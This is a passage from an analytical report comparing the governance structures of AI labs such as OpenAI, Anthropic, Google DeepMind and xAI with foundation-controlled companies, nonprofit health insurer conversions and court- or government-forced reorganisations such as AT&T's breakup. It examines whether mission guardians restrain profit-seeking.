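OpenAI gave up much of its original structure because it needed investors' money. DeepMind didn't have to raise money after Google bought it in 2014, and this may have protected its research better than an unusual charter would have. As Smith describes in Sifted, DeepMind operated largely independently for years and could use its parent's cash and hardware for research with no immediate commercial use. That research included safety work and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's staff had no tender offer to lose if a director made an unpopular decision, and no funding round depended on launching a product.

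This is a good argument about fundraising, but labs also face pressure from competitors. Google had plenty of money in 2023 and still reorganised its AI research within months of ChatGPT's success. The protection also depends on the parent company's patience. DeepMind's researchers had freedom because Google chose to give it to them, and Google refused their request for a legal right to keep it.

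The argument works less well for xAI because its parent, SpaceX, isn't rich in the same way. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The satellite internet service Starlink brought in nearly 70% of 2025 revenue, but SpaceX as a whole still lost $4.9 billion that year. These figures treat the companies as already merged. xAI no longer has to raise money under its own name, but SpaceX now needs outside money instead. Four months after buying xAI, it carried out what was then the largest public offering on record.

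### Does a guardian go with different conduct?

The most direct comparison is Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published on the day Anthropic began trading. It examines Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make similar promises to benefit humanity but have different legal structures. Lévesque describes each structure, compares it with what the company has done, and then looks for ways to enforce the mission. Because OpenAI has changed over time, she can also compare it with its earlier self. If structure made a large difference, the companies should behave differently when money and mission conflict.

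Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that they don't, writing that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Her *Coming Soon* (2026), an advance summary, adds that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but will also give activist shareholders and securities regulators more influence.

Much of the record supports Lévesque. Google ended DeepMind's bid for independence, OpenAI removed its profit caps, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But companies have not put money first in every conflict. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and 11 days after her report came out, it delayed its next training run. Both decisions probably cost it some revenue, even if the delay was short.

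Lévesque leaves out xAI, which is the most useful contrast because it has neither a separate mission guardian nor, since 2024, a public benefit duty. For its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had outside experts grade seven developers, including all four companies. The table shows each company's results and whether it had a guardian at the time.

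| Company | Separate guardian in July 2025 | Reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | C− |
| xAI | No | No | D |

The grades correspond closely to which companies have a guardian, but this is partly circular, because a company earns some credit for having one. "Company structure and mandate" is one of the index's indicators, and Future of Life Institute (2025) praises Anthropic's as "fine-tuned for the ability to handle extreme events". The testing column avoids this problem, and in it Google DeepMind resembles OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI differs from all three. None of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control. The next edition's result was similar. Euronews (2025) reported that none of eight companies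 had a credible plan to prevent a catastrophe.

Four companies are too few to distinguish the effect of structure from chance. If structure has no influence and exactly one company fails a test, there is still a 50% chance that it is one of the two without a guardian. If exactly two fail, there is a one in six chance that they are the two without a guardian.

Comparing more companies would not solve every problem, because nobody assigned these structures at random. Founders who worry about catastrophic risks are more likely both to create a guardian and to test for those risks, so companies with guardians might test more even if the guardians had no effect. xAI was only two years old in July 2025, and its conduct may reflect its age or Musk's priorities more than its charter. A lab that gave up too much money for its mission might never have become a leading company, and so would be missing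 from these comparisons.

The four also have ties to one another. Google owns part of Anthropic and has invested in SpaceX, Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and Musk co-founded OpenAI after investing in DeepMind.

Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that special structures add little because directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to consider the public interest, and that unusual structures may put off the investors and staff that responsible developers need. Google DeepMind's testing record gives some support to the first point. The second has not held up so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised enormous sums.

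Even a company with a guardian usually leaves release decisions to its executives. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can overrule that decision, but for most releases the process is probably much like Google DeepMind's.

The companies differ most clearly in how easily they can abandon their structures. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, two attorneys general could press it to change its 2024 plan. xAI dropped its public benefit status and nobody outside the company noticed for more than a year, while Google ended DeepMind's hopes of independence in private talks. A guardian seems to make such changes slower and more public, but it has done less to protect particular safety promises, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause.

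## Large companies controlled by foundations, trusts or independent boards

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are too new for anyone to know whether their control will last. The foundation has held its Class N shares for little more than a year, and the trust elected its first director in 2024. Other foundations and trusts have controlled large companies for generations. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's operated for 25 years under a board that its owner had promised not to remove.

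### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the capital through an investment company, Novo Holdings, but has 77% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable. The difference comes from unlisted A shares, which each carry ten times as many votes as a listed B share. A shares make up roughly 24% of the capital, which gives them about 76% of the votes. The foundation owns all the A shares and its statutes forbid it to sell them, so no bidder can buy control. The dividends it receives help pay for research grants and humanitarian work.

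In August 2025 Novo Nordisk appointed a new chief executive to revive sales of Wegovy. The directors and the foundation agreed that the board also needed new members, but disagreed about how many. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the directors had wanted to add particular skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, said the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

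The directors agreed to an election for a new board rather than force a vote they were certain to lose. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reports that Helge Lund, the company's chair, said they had taken the foundation's majority into account when they called the shareholder meeting. Lund and six other directors left at that meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. Only Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, and four directors elected by employees stayed. Shareholders elected four new directors, including Sørensen as chair. He ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, and Deccan Herald lists him as not independent. He plans to stay for three years at most.

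OpenAI's directors also had full legal power when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but they gave way within five days. Novo Nordisk's foundation probably met less resistance partly because it was replacing directors, whom most staff hardly know, rather than a popular chief executive. Investors also had little reason to object, since the foundation wanted the company to sell more drugs. The Novo Nordisk case is good evidence that a foundation can remove a board quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a foundation would do so to make a company give up profit.

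### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, so researchers in Denmark can compare many foundation-controlled companies with companies that have other owners. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has made such comparisons since the 1990s. There was reason to expect foundation-controlled companies to do poorly, because nobody at a foundation gets richer when the company does well, and no outsider can buy the company and replace bad managers.

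Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies, the foundation-owned ones were about as profitable as the rest and grew about as fast. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as others. The differences in stability are clearer. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners less often, kept their managers longer, borrowed less and survived longer.

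The survival result is the hardest to interpret, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has already succeeded. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new companies last 20 years, and that 6 of those 10 last another 20, whoever owns them. A 20-year-old company given to a foundation then has a 60% chance of reaching 40, compared with 6% for a new company. Comparing the two would make foundation-owned companies look ten times as likely to reach 40, even if foundation ownership had no effect.

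Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. But they can't observe every reason one founder sets up a foundation and another sells, and founders who care most about their company's future may also have built sturdier companies. The profitability result is more reassuring, since it at least suggests that foundation ownership doesn't do much harm.

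It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI. Companies that borrow little and grow steadily can do well under a foundation, but OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous amounts of outside money. A company's long survival also doesn't show how its owner would choose between profit and purpose, since a company can last a century without its owner having to make that choice.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

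The trustees of the Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate company, tried to give up that control. In 2002 the trust had 77% of the votes and 31% of the common shares, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. Novo Nordisk's foundation now has the same share of the votes in its company.

The Hershey trust's duty under a 1909 deed is to support the Milton Hershey School for children from low-income families, not to serve Hershey's shareholders (Fortune, 2016). By 2002, more than half of the trust's endowment was in Hershey shares. That July, the trustees announced that they were seeking a buyer for the company so they could diversify. This was ordinary prudence for a charity, because a decade of poor chocolate sales could have left the school short of money.

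Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the county court that oversees charitable trusts to block any sale. He argued that a sale could devastate the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. The trustees' lawyer replied that Fisher was exceeding his authority and intruding on their lawful powers, Fox News reported. Judge Warren Morgan granted Fisher a temporary injunction.

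By then the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury had made a lower joint bid. On 17 September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. They said Wrigley's mixture of cash and stock would not have diversified the endowment enough and the joint bid was too low. The court case was only "in the back of people's minds", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. The trustees then promised Fisher that they would not sell control without the court's approval. The next month, Morgan criticised them for losing interest in the trust's charitable purpose and ordered them to notify the attorney general promptly of any future plan to sell (PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*).

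Fisher may have protected the town at the school's expense. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that Hershey's share price, adjusted for market movements, rose more than 25% on news of the possible sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They estimate that blocking the sale cost all shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Share prices don't measure the value of jobs in the town, but the trust exists to support the school. An attorney general with the power to protect a charity's purpose can also use that power to replace the purpose with another public interest or a political one.

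The trust continued to use its control, stopping a possible deal with Cadbury in 2007 and a Hershey bid for Cadbury in 2010. Keeping the shares had not ruined the school. Its endowment had grown to $12.1 billion by 2016, though Hershey stock by then made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments.

State officials also investigated the trustees' pay, perks and spending on property several times, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In 2016 the trust dismissed an executive who had pleaded guilty to fraud over campaign contributions, Fortune (2016) reports. It also dismissed its chief compliance officer, whose letter about the trustees' feuds had leaked. Other shareholders could do nothing because the trust could outvote them all. Only the state could put pressure on the trustees, who agreed in principle to reforms in July 2016.

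### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no controlling shares, so they relied on a contract. Unilever, the consumer goods group, agreed to buy the company for $326 million in April 2000 and accepted a permanent independent board as part of the deal. A Unilever lawyer later said that Unilever could not simply wait for the arrangement to expire.

*Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), a court filing by one of the two founders, includes the text of the merger agreement. The agreement set up a board of 11: the chief executive, seven independent directors, two people chosen by an outside organisation and one chosen by Unilever. The independent directors picked their own successors, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The agreement divided decisions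 as follows.

| Decision | Who had the final say |
| --- | --- |
| Social mission and the essential integrity of the brand | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, unless a majority of the board reasonably found a plan inconsistent with the brand |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it could not reach agreement with the board and chief executive |
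| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The board used these powers in ways that didn't threaten Unilever much. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from one side of the current lawsuit, describes how the directors prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards against genetically modified ones.

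The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever bypassed the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli rights to a local businessman. The board voted 5 to 2 to sue, but a court refused to block the sale. The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibilities and, under the settlement and a later amendment, to pay $25 million to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

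In November 2024 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again, saying it had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added that it had suppressed criticism of President Trump and removed a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denies censorship and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

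#### After the separation from Unilever

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025. Ben & Jerry's made up 1.8% of Unilever's sales but makes up almost 14% of Magnum's, according to Ynetnews' *Unilever-backed audit finds deficiencies in financial controls, governance at Ben & Jerry's Foundation*. A boycott or political dispute over the brand could therefore hurt Magnum nearly eight times as much as it would have hurt Unilever, relative to each company's sales.

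Within ten days, Magnum had changed the rules on who could be a director. A retroactive nine-year limit on service disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. Three more had to complete training and accept new conditions or lose their seats (Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025)). By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)).

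The owners argue that they lawfully amended the bylaws. The former directors say the amendment amounted to removing them. Their argument is strong, because a promise not to remove directors means little if the owner can disqualify them, but they may struggle to enforce that promise. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, could sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments can also proceed.

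This weakness goes back to the merger agreement of 2000, in which Unilever made its promises to Ben & Jerry's, the company it was about to own. The agreement listed a few clauses that outsiders could enforce, such as those on staff benefits, but the clause containing the board's powers was not one of them. DeepMind's agreement with Google had the same weakness.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the charity. Cohen says the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice, but it is unknown whether they will ever oppose Magnum.

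The charity plans to suspend its work on 31 December unless a court restores its funding. It received about $5 million a year from Ben & Jerry's, but the merger agreement guaranteed the money for only ten years. After that, Unilever could stop paying if the charity's work ceased to be "reasonably acceptable" to it. Magnum says the closure is the trustees' choice. Ynetnews reports that an audit found weak financial controls. The charity says the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has never let it see the report. Magnum also accuses Mittal of abusive behaviour, and she is suing for defamation.

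The dispute with Magnum has not obviously reduced Ben & Jerry's sales, which grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). Some customers may not have noticed the dispute, and others may prefer a less political brand.

### Votes, information, staff and income

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had enough votes to replace the company's board in 24 days without going to court. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, had been in court for nearly two years when Judge Castel ruled that they could not bring most of their claims. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors, which puts it much closer to Novo Nordisk's model. It can also veto bylaw changes that single out its Class N shares, and a similar protection might have stopped Magnum's eligibility rules at Ben & Jerry's.

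The Danish foundation could also judge for itself how the company was doing, because Kutay sat on the board, Sørensen had run the company for 16 years, and Novo Holdings employs professional investors. Ben & Jerry's directors relied on managers whom Unilever could dismiss. The directors allege in their brief that an executive told the brand's chief executive, "You need to fix your board", and that the owners later restricted managers' contact with them. Anthropic's trustees elect directors but depend on the company for most of their information.

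However, a foundation and its company can be too closely tied. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that companies performed better when the people running the foundation were more separate from those running the business. A foundation's directors may find it easier to criticise managers if they don't manage the company themselves. The finding counts against Sørensen's appointment as chair, at least if it lasts, and against the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. But the study measured financial performance, so it can't show whether separation also protects a mission.

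A guardian also needs money that the company can't cut off. Hershey's trustees had a large endowment, so they could ignore the company's management, whereas the Ben & Jerry's charity is closing because it had one main source of income. Hershey is also an example of the risk of giving trustees money and votes without close supervision. Denmark has a public authority that supervises foundations that own businesses, while Pennsylvania's attorney general often stepped in only after something had gone wrong.

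There is much less evidence about whether guardians use their power against profit. Ben & Jerry's directors did so most openly when they gave up sales in the West Bank, and they had the weakest rights of the three. Hershey's trustees turned down a high offer for the company, but only after a court intervened, and they gave financial reasons. Novo Nordisk's foundation used its votes to get the drug company run better, which an ordinary controlling shareholder would also have wanted.

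## How nonprofit health insurers became companies, and what the public received

In the 1990s, several American nonprofit health insurers became ordinary companies, and new foundations received cash or shares in exchange. Hershey's trustees and the Danish foundations, by contrast, kept control of large companies. EyesOnOpenAI sees one of these insurers, Blue Cross of California, as the precedent for OpenAI, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

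### The charitable-assets rule

A charity may sell its business, but whatever it receives must stay in charitable use, as tax law requires of assets given to a tax-exempt body (Fortune, 2024). The charity must also get fair market value. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) adds that the price must come from arm's-length bargaining, in which buyer and seller act independently. If a charity gives up a business worth $1 billion, it must receive $1 billion in cash, shares or other property. The business can then work for its shareholders while the charity uses the proceeds to serve the public, usually through grants.

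Disputes are usually over what the charity's business is worth rather than the rule itself, because the managers who know the business best often gain from a low valuation, either as buyers or as future employees of the buyer. A charity has no stockholders to object to a low price, so the public depends on a state regulator to object.

### Health Net

In California, a nonprofit health maintenance organisation (HMO) that became for-profit had to give a charitable foundation an amount equal to its fair market value. An HMO is an insurer that provides care through a network of doctors and hospitals. In May 1991, news emerged that Health Net, the state's second-largest HMO, planned to become for-profit and sell itself to 32 of its managers. Health Net had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, said that as a nonprofit it couldn't raise capital to rebuild its reserves,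 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*.

The managers' plan valued Health Net at $108 million, about two and a half times the $42.6 million it had earned the year before. The managers would pay only $1.5 million of this themselves. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Health Net would pay $15 million upfront and the rest over 15 years. The HMO's own income would therefore cover most of its purchase price. The delay also made the offer worth less than $108 million. If the remaining $93 million came in equal yearly instalments without interest, the whole offer was worth about $62 million at a discount rate of 10%.

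Outsiders soon bid more for Health Net, which rejected $135 million from an insurer and $200 million from an investor group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Health Net raised its own offer to $127 million, while rival offers reached $300 million. Bidders complained that the managers dominated the board judging their offers, and Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, called the plan "stealing the public's money" (Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net’s For-Profit Plan*).

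In February 1992 the state's corporations commissioner, Thomas Sayles, announced a settlement of $300 million for the public, nearly three times the first offer. The new California Wellness Foundation would get $75 million at once and $225 million later, this time with interest, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). None of the outside bidders won Health Net, but their offers had given Sayles a market price to compare with the managers' estimate.

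### Blue Cross of California and WellPoint

Blue Cross plans are separate insurers that license their name from a national association. Blue Cross of California at first stayed a nonprofit, as OpenAI did in 2019, and moved most of its private health coverage into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. WellPoint sold about a fifth of its stock to the public in 1993. The nonprofit kept 80 million shares with ten votes each, which gave it about 98% of the votes.

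California's regulators approved this without requiring any payment to charity. The state legislature then considered a bill to require one, and Blue Cross averted it in August 1993 by agreeing to make contributions, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. Blue Cross promised $100 million over 20 years. The Department of Corporations later decided that the transfer had failed to protect charitable assets, and its commissioner, Gary Mendoza, pressed for more.

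In May 1994 Blue Cross offered to add 12 million WellPoint shares, worth $363 million, and $25 million in cash to its earlier promise. Its stake in WellPoint was then worth $2.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), so its promises totaled about a fifth of the stake. Mendoza's department hired its own consultants to value the company. Blue Cross, whose first promise equaled 3% of the final amount, eventually agreed to give everything, more than $3.2 billion, to two foundations, according to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey by the consumer health group Community Catalyst.

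WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, told Governing that charitable interests "were the beneficiaries of our good performance". WellPoint's growth as a listed company did make Blue Cross's 80% stake more valuable. But Blue Cross was a charity, so most of that growth already belonged to one.

Mendoza approved the plan in September 1995 as part of a merger between WellPoint and another insurer. The merger collapsed that winter, leaving the foundations' money in doubt until Blue Cross and WellPoint agreed on a recapitalisation in February 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996), each old WellPoint share brought $10 in cash and 0.667 of a new share. Blue Cross's 80 million shares therefore brought $800 million in cash and about 53 million new shares. The new shares made up most of the remaining $2.4 billion.

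The shares went to the California HealthCare Foundation, which began with 80.4% of the new WellPoint. The other charity, the California Endowment, was a private foundation. US tax law generally stops private foundations from keeping more than 20% of a company, which may explain why the settlement created two charities.

#### Why the foundation lost its votes

The national Blue Cross association would license its name to WellPoint only if the company was independent of any large shareholder, including the foundation. The foundation accepted limits on its votes because it thought the name added a lot to the value of its shares. California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) set a timetable:

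- Until May 1999, the foundation could itself hold shares with up to 50% of the votes.
- From May 1999 to May 2001, the limit was 20%.
- After that, it could hold no more than the ownership limit for other shareholders.

The foundation had to place any shares above the limit with Wilmington Trust, a trustee that voted them under fixed rules. In director elections, the trustee had to support candidates nominated through WellPoint's own procedures. It also had to oppose new bylaws and the removal of directors unless the board agreed, though it could support removing a director for serious misconduct. On most other matters, it voted in the same proportions as the other shareholders. The foundation still received the dividends and could tell the trustee to sell the shares.

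The agreement did not require the foundation to sell its shares, but the foundation had little reason to keep them. Its surplus shares gave it no influence, it needed cash for grants, and most of its wealth depended on one insurer. By June 1997 the foundation held 29.9 million shares, or 43% of the company. WellPoint Health Networks' *Amended and Restated Registration Rights Agreement* (1997) set terms for orderly sales. The foundation could demand a public offering once a year if the shares were worth at least $75 million, and WellPoint could choose to buy them first at a recent average price.

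Selling meant missing some of WellPoint's later growth. Anthem, another insurer, bought the company in 2004 for about $21 billion, though WellPoint had grown partly by buying other companies. But the money from the sales has lasted, and the California Endowment alone still has more than $3 billion.

Other states did much worse. Nevada's Blue Cross plan merged into Colorado's in 1996 before regulators had valued it, and Nevada received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. Colorado's plan then agreed that if it left a deal with Anthem for a higher bidder, Anthem would get half the difference between the bids. Community Catalyst reports that WellPoint withdrew a $266 million offer when the plan would not say whether those terms still applied, and that Anthem bought the plan for $155 million.

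### Maryland refuses CareFirst

WellPoint was also the proposed buyer in the case where a regulator most firmly opposed a conversion. In January 2002 CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, DC, asked to become for-profit and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, a price the companies later raised to $1.37 billion, all in cash. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and rejected the plan on 5 March 2003.

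The staff report from the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) is unusually clear about how to value a charity's business. The investment bank Blackstone used four valuation methods in August 2002.

| Method | How it works | CareFirst's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar listed companies | Apply their price relative to earnings and other measures, then add 20% to 30% for control | $1.38 billion to $1.89 billion |
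| Earlier takeovers | Apply the prices buyers paid for similar insurers | $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion |
| Discounted cash flow | Forecast future cash and reduce it for delay and risk | $1.35 billion to $1.75 billion |
| Discounted cash flow plus synergies | Add half the gains WellPoint expected from the merger | $1.68 billion to $2.25 billion |

Blackstone reduced its overall valuation range for CareFirst to between $1.45 billion and $1.65 billion in February 2003, partly because the market had fallen. Similar insurers had dropped from 17.1 times their earnings in August to 13.3 times. Based on CareFirst's 2002 earnings of $104 million, that change alone would have cut its value from roughly $1.78 billion to $1.38 billion. WellPoint's offer was still $80 million below the low end of Blackstone's new range and $280 million below the high end.

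Larsen treated Blackstone's range as a minimum, because CareFirst had not tried to get the best price. The board had no valuation before it invited bids. Its investment bank, which later declared the price fair, stood to earn a $13 million fee, most of which depended on the deal. A rival insurer, Trigon, first offered $1.3 billion and was prepared to pay more, but CareFirst never asked it to. Instead, CareFirst encouraged WellPoint to match Trigon's offer, and then negotiated with both over board seats, jobs and bonuses.

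The original deal gave CareFirst's executives $68 million in bonuses. WellPoint admitted that it would otherwise have paid this money as part of the purchase price, so the bonuses reduced what the public would receive. Maryland's legislature banned such payments in 2002. The companies then dropped the bonuses and added their value to the price, but they also replaced the executives' severance rights with retention bonuses. Larsen found that these broke the new law too, and that violation alone was enough to block the deal.

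He also rejected CareFirst's main reason for converting, which was that it needed outside capital to compete. His experts found that it could pay for the investments it needed, apart from acquisitions. The directors had barely considered their nonprofit mission of providing insurance at "minimum cost and expense".

Even a fair price might not have made up for the loss of CareFirst's nonprofit mission. Consultants estimated that a foundation with a $1 billion endowment could spend about $40 million a year. With matching federal money, this would extend public insurance to between 17,000 and 32,000 more adults, while CareFirst insured 3.24 million people. If WellPoint had raised premiums or dropped unprofitable customers, the foundation could have spent much of its money repairing the damage. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) therefore distinguishes a nonprofit's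 sale price from the value of its mission.

WellPoint did not appeal. Maryland banned CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board, according to Capital News Service (2003). The state also set new limits on pay, which a later commissioner applied in 2008 to cut the former chief executive's severance from $18 million to about $9 million, Insurance Journal (2008) reported.

### How far the comparison with OpenAI goes

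OpenAI's nonprofit also had to receive full value for what it gave up, and Taylor promised in 2024 that it would. As at Health Net, an outside bid gave regulators a figure to compare with the insiders' figure. Musk's 2025 bid was more than three times the reported value of the stake then planned for the nonprofit. The 26% stake it received, along with a warrant, was worth more than Musk had offered. The bid was probably not the only reason for the increase, since OpenAI's valuation had also risen sharply.

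The nonprofit's claim on OpenAI was much harder for regulators to value than the insurers were. CareFirst had steady profits and several publicly traded competitors, and Blackstone's highest estimate of its value was only 1.7 times the lowest. When OpenAI's plans emerged in 2024, valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit's claim was worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*.

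Most of this uncertainty came from the nonprofit's right to all profits above the investors' caps, a claim with no upper limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps total $1 trillion and that OpenAI's lifetime payouts have three possible values.

| Total payout | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% stake | Chance, hopeful forecast | Chance, cautious forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion | 90% | 90.8% |
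| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion | 9% | 9% |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Average, hopeful forecast** | **$280 billion** | **$216 billion** | | |
| **Average, cautious forecast** | **$128 billion** | **$175 billion** | | |

The old claim is worth more than the new stake only if the chance of the $20 trillion outcome is above roughly 0.5%. A regulator could not determine from comparable companies or past takeovers whether that chance is 0.2% or 1%. The example leaves out the warrant and any extra growth that the restructuring made possible, both of which favour the new terms.

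Control is even harder to price. Blackstone's premium of 20% to 30% would come to between $100 billion and $150 billion on a $500 billion company. The OpenAI nonprofit couldn't claim all of that, because it kept the power to appoint directors, but it did give up other powers, including its authority over AGI. The premium also measures what control is worth to a buyer who wants higher profits. A charity may want control so that it can accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and nobody trades that right on a market. The power the nonprofit kept shouldn't count as part of its payment, since it already had that power.

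OpenAI also faced a weaker form of review. CareFirst had to prove that its deal served the public, so it lost when the experts disagreed. OpenAI only had to persuade two attorneys general not to object, and either one would probably have had to go to court to stop it.

The insurers' foundations became independent of the businesses that had funded them, but the OpenAI Foundation has not separated from OpenAI. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". EyesOnOpenAI wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, as Blue Cross did. That would have made the charity's money independent of OpenAI's performance and management. But if the new charity had also given up its votes, as the California HealthCare Foundation did, it could not have halted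 the release of a dangerous model. Grants could not have replaced that power, whereas a health foundation can still pay for clinics after it loses control of an insurer.

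## AT&T, Purdue Pharma and TikTok, reorganised under compulsion

CareFirst needed Maryland's permission to convert, so the state could stop the deal by refusing. Making owners give up a company they want to keep is harder. American authorities have tried this with three very large businesses, using a different power each time. The Justice Department broke up the telephone company AT&T under antitrust law. Lawsuits over opioids pushed Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, into a bankruptcy that ended its owners' control. Congress told the Chinese company ByteDance to give up the video app TikTok in the United States or see it banned.

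### AT&T

In 1974 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. It carried long-distance calls, owned the local companies that served most homes and offices, made equipment through Western Electric and did research at Bell Labs. That November the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, arguing that the company used its local monopoly to hold back competitors in other markets. A long-distance rival such as MCI could reach most customers only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T could make those connections expensive or inconvenient.

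The trial began in 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. In September he refused to dismiss the case and indicated that the government's evidence was strong. AT&T agreed to settle on 8 January 1982. Greene still had to decide whether the settlement served the public interest, and he demanded changes before approving it in August. One change strengthened the local companies' finances by giving them the Yellow Pages directories. The separation took effect on 1 January 1984, nine years after the lawsuit began and almost two years after the settlement.

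The settlement separated the local monopolies from the businesses that faced competition. AT&T grouped its 22 local companies under seven new regional ones, which became known as the Baby Bells. The figures in the table are approximate.

| | AT&T kept | The seven regional companies received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | Long distance, Western Electric, Bell Labs | Local telephone service, Yellow Pages, most uses of the Bell name |
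| Assets | $34 billion | $115 billion |
| Employees | 370,000 | 600,000 |

Most employees stayed with the work they had been doing, so those who maintained local lines joined a regional company and those who ran long-distance switches remained at AT&T. A 1984 federal law let many employees keep their pension credit if they later moved between the separated companies. Jobs were less secure than under the monopoly, and AT&T cut tens of thousands of them over the following decade.

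AT&T's shareholders kept their stock and received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they held, so an investor with 100 AT&T shares received 70 regional shares. Under this arrangement, called a spin-off, nobody had to find a buyer for more than $100 billion of telephone lines or agree on a price, because the same people still owned the same assets. The regional companies' shares then beat the market for the rest of the 1980s.

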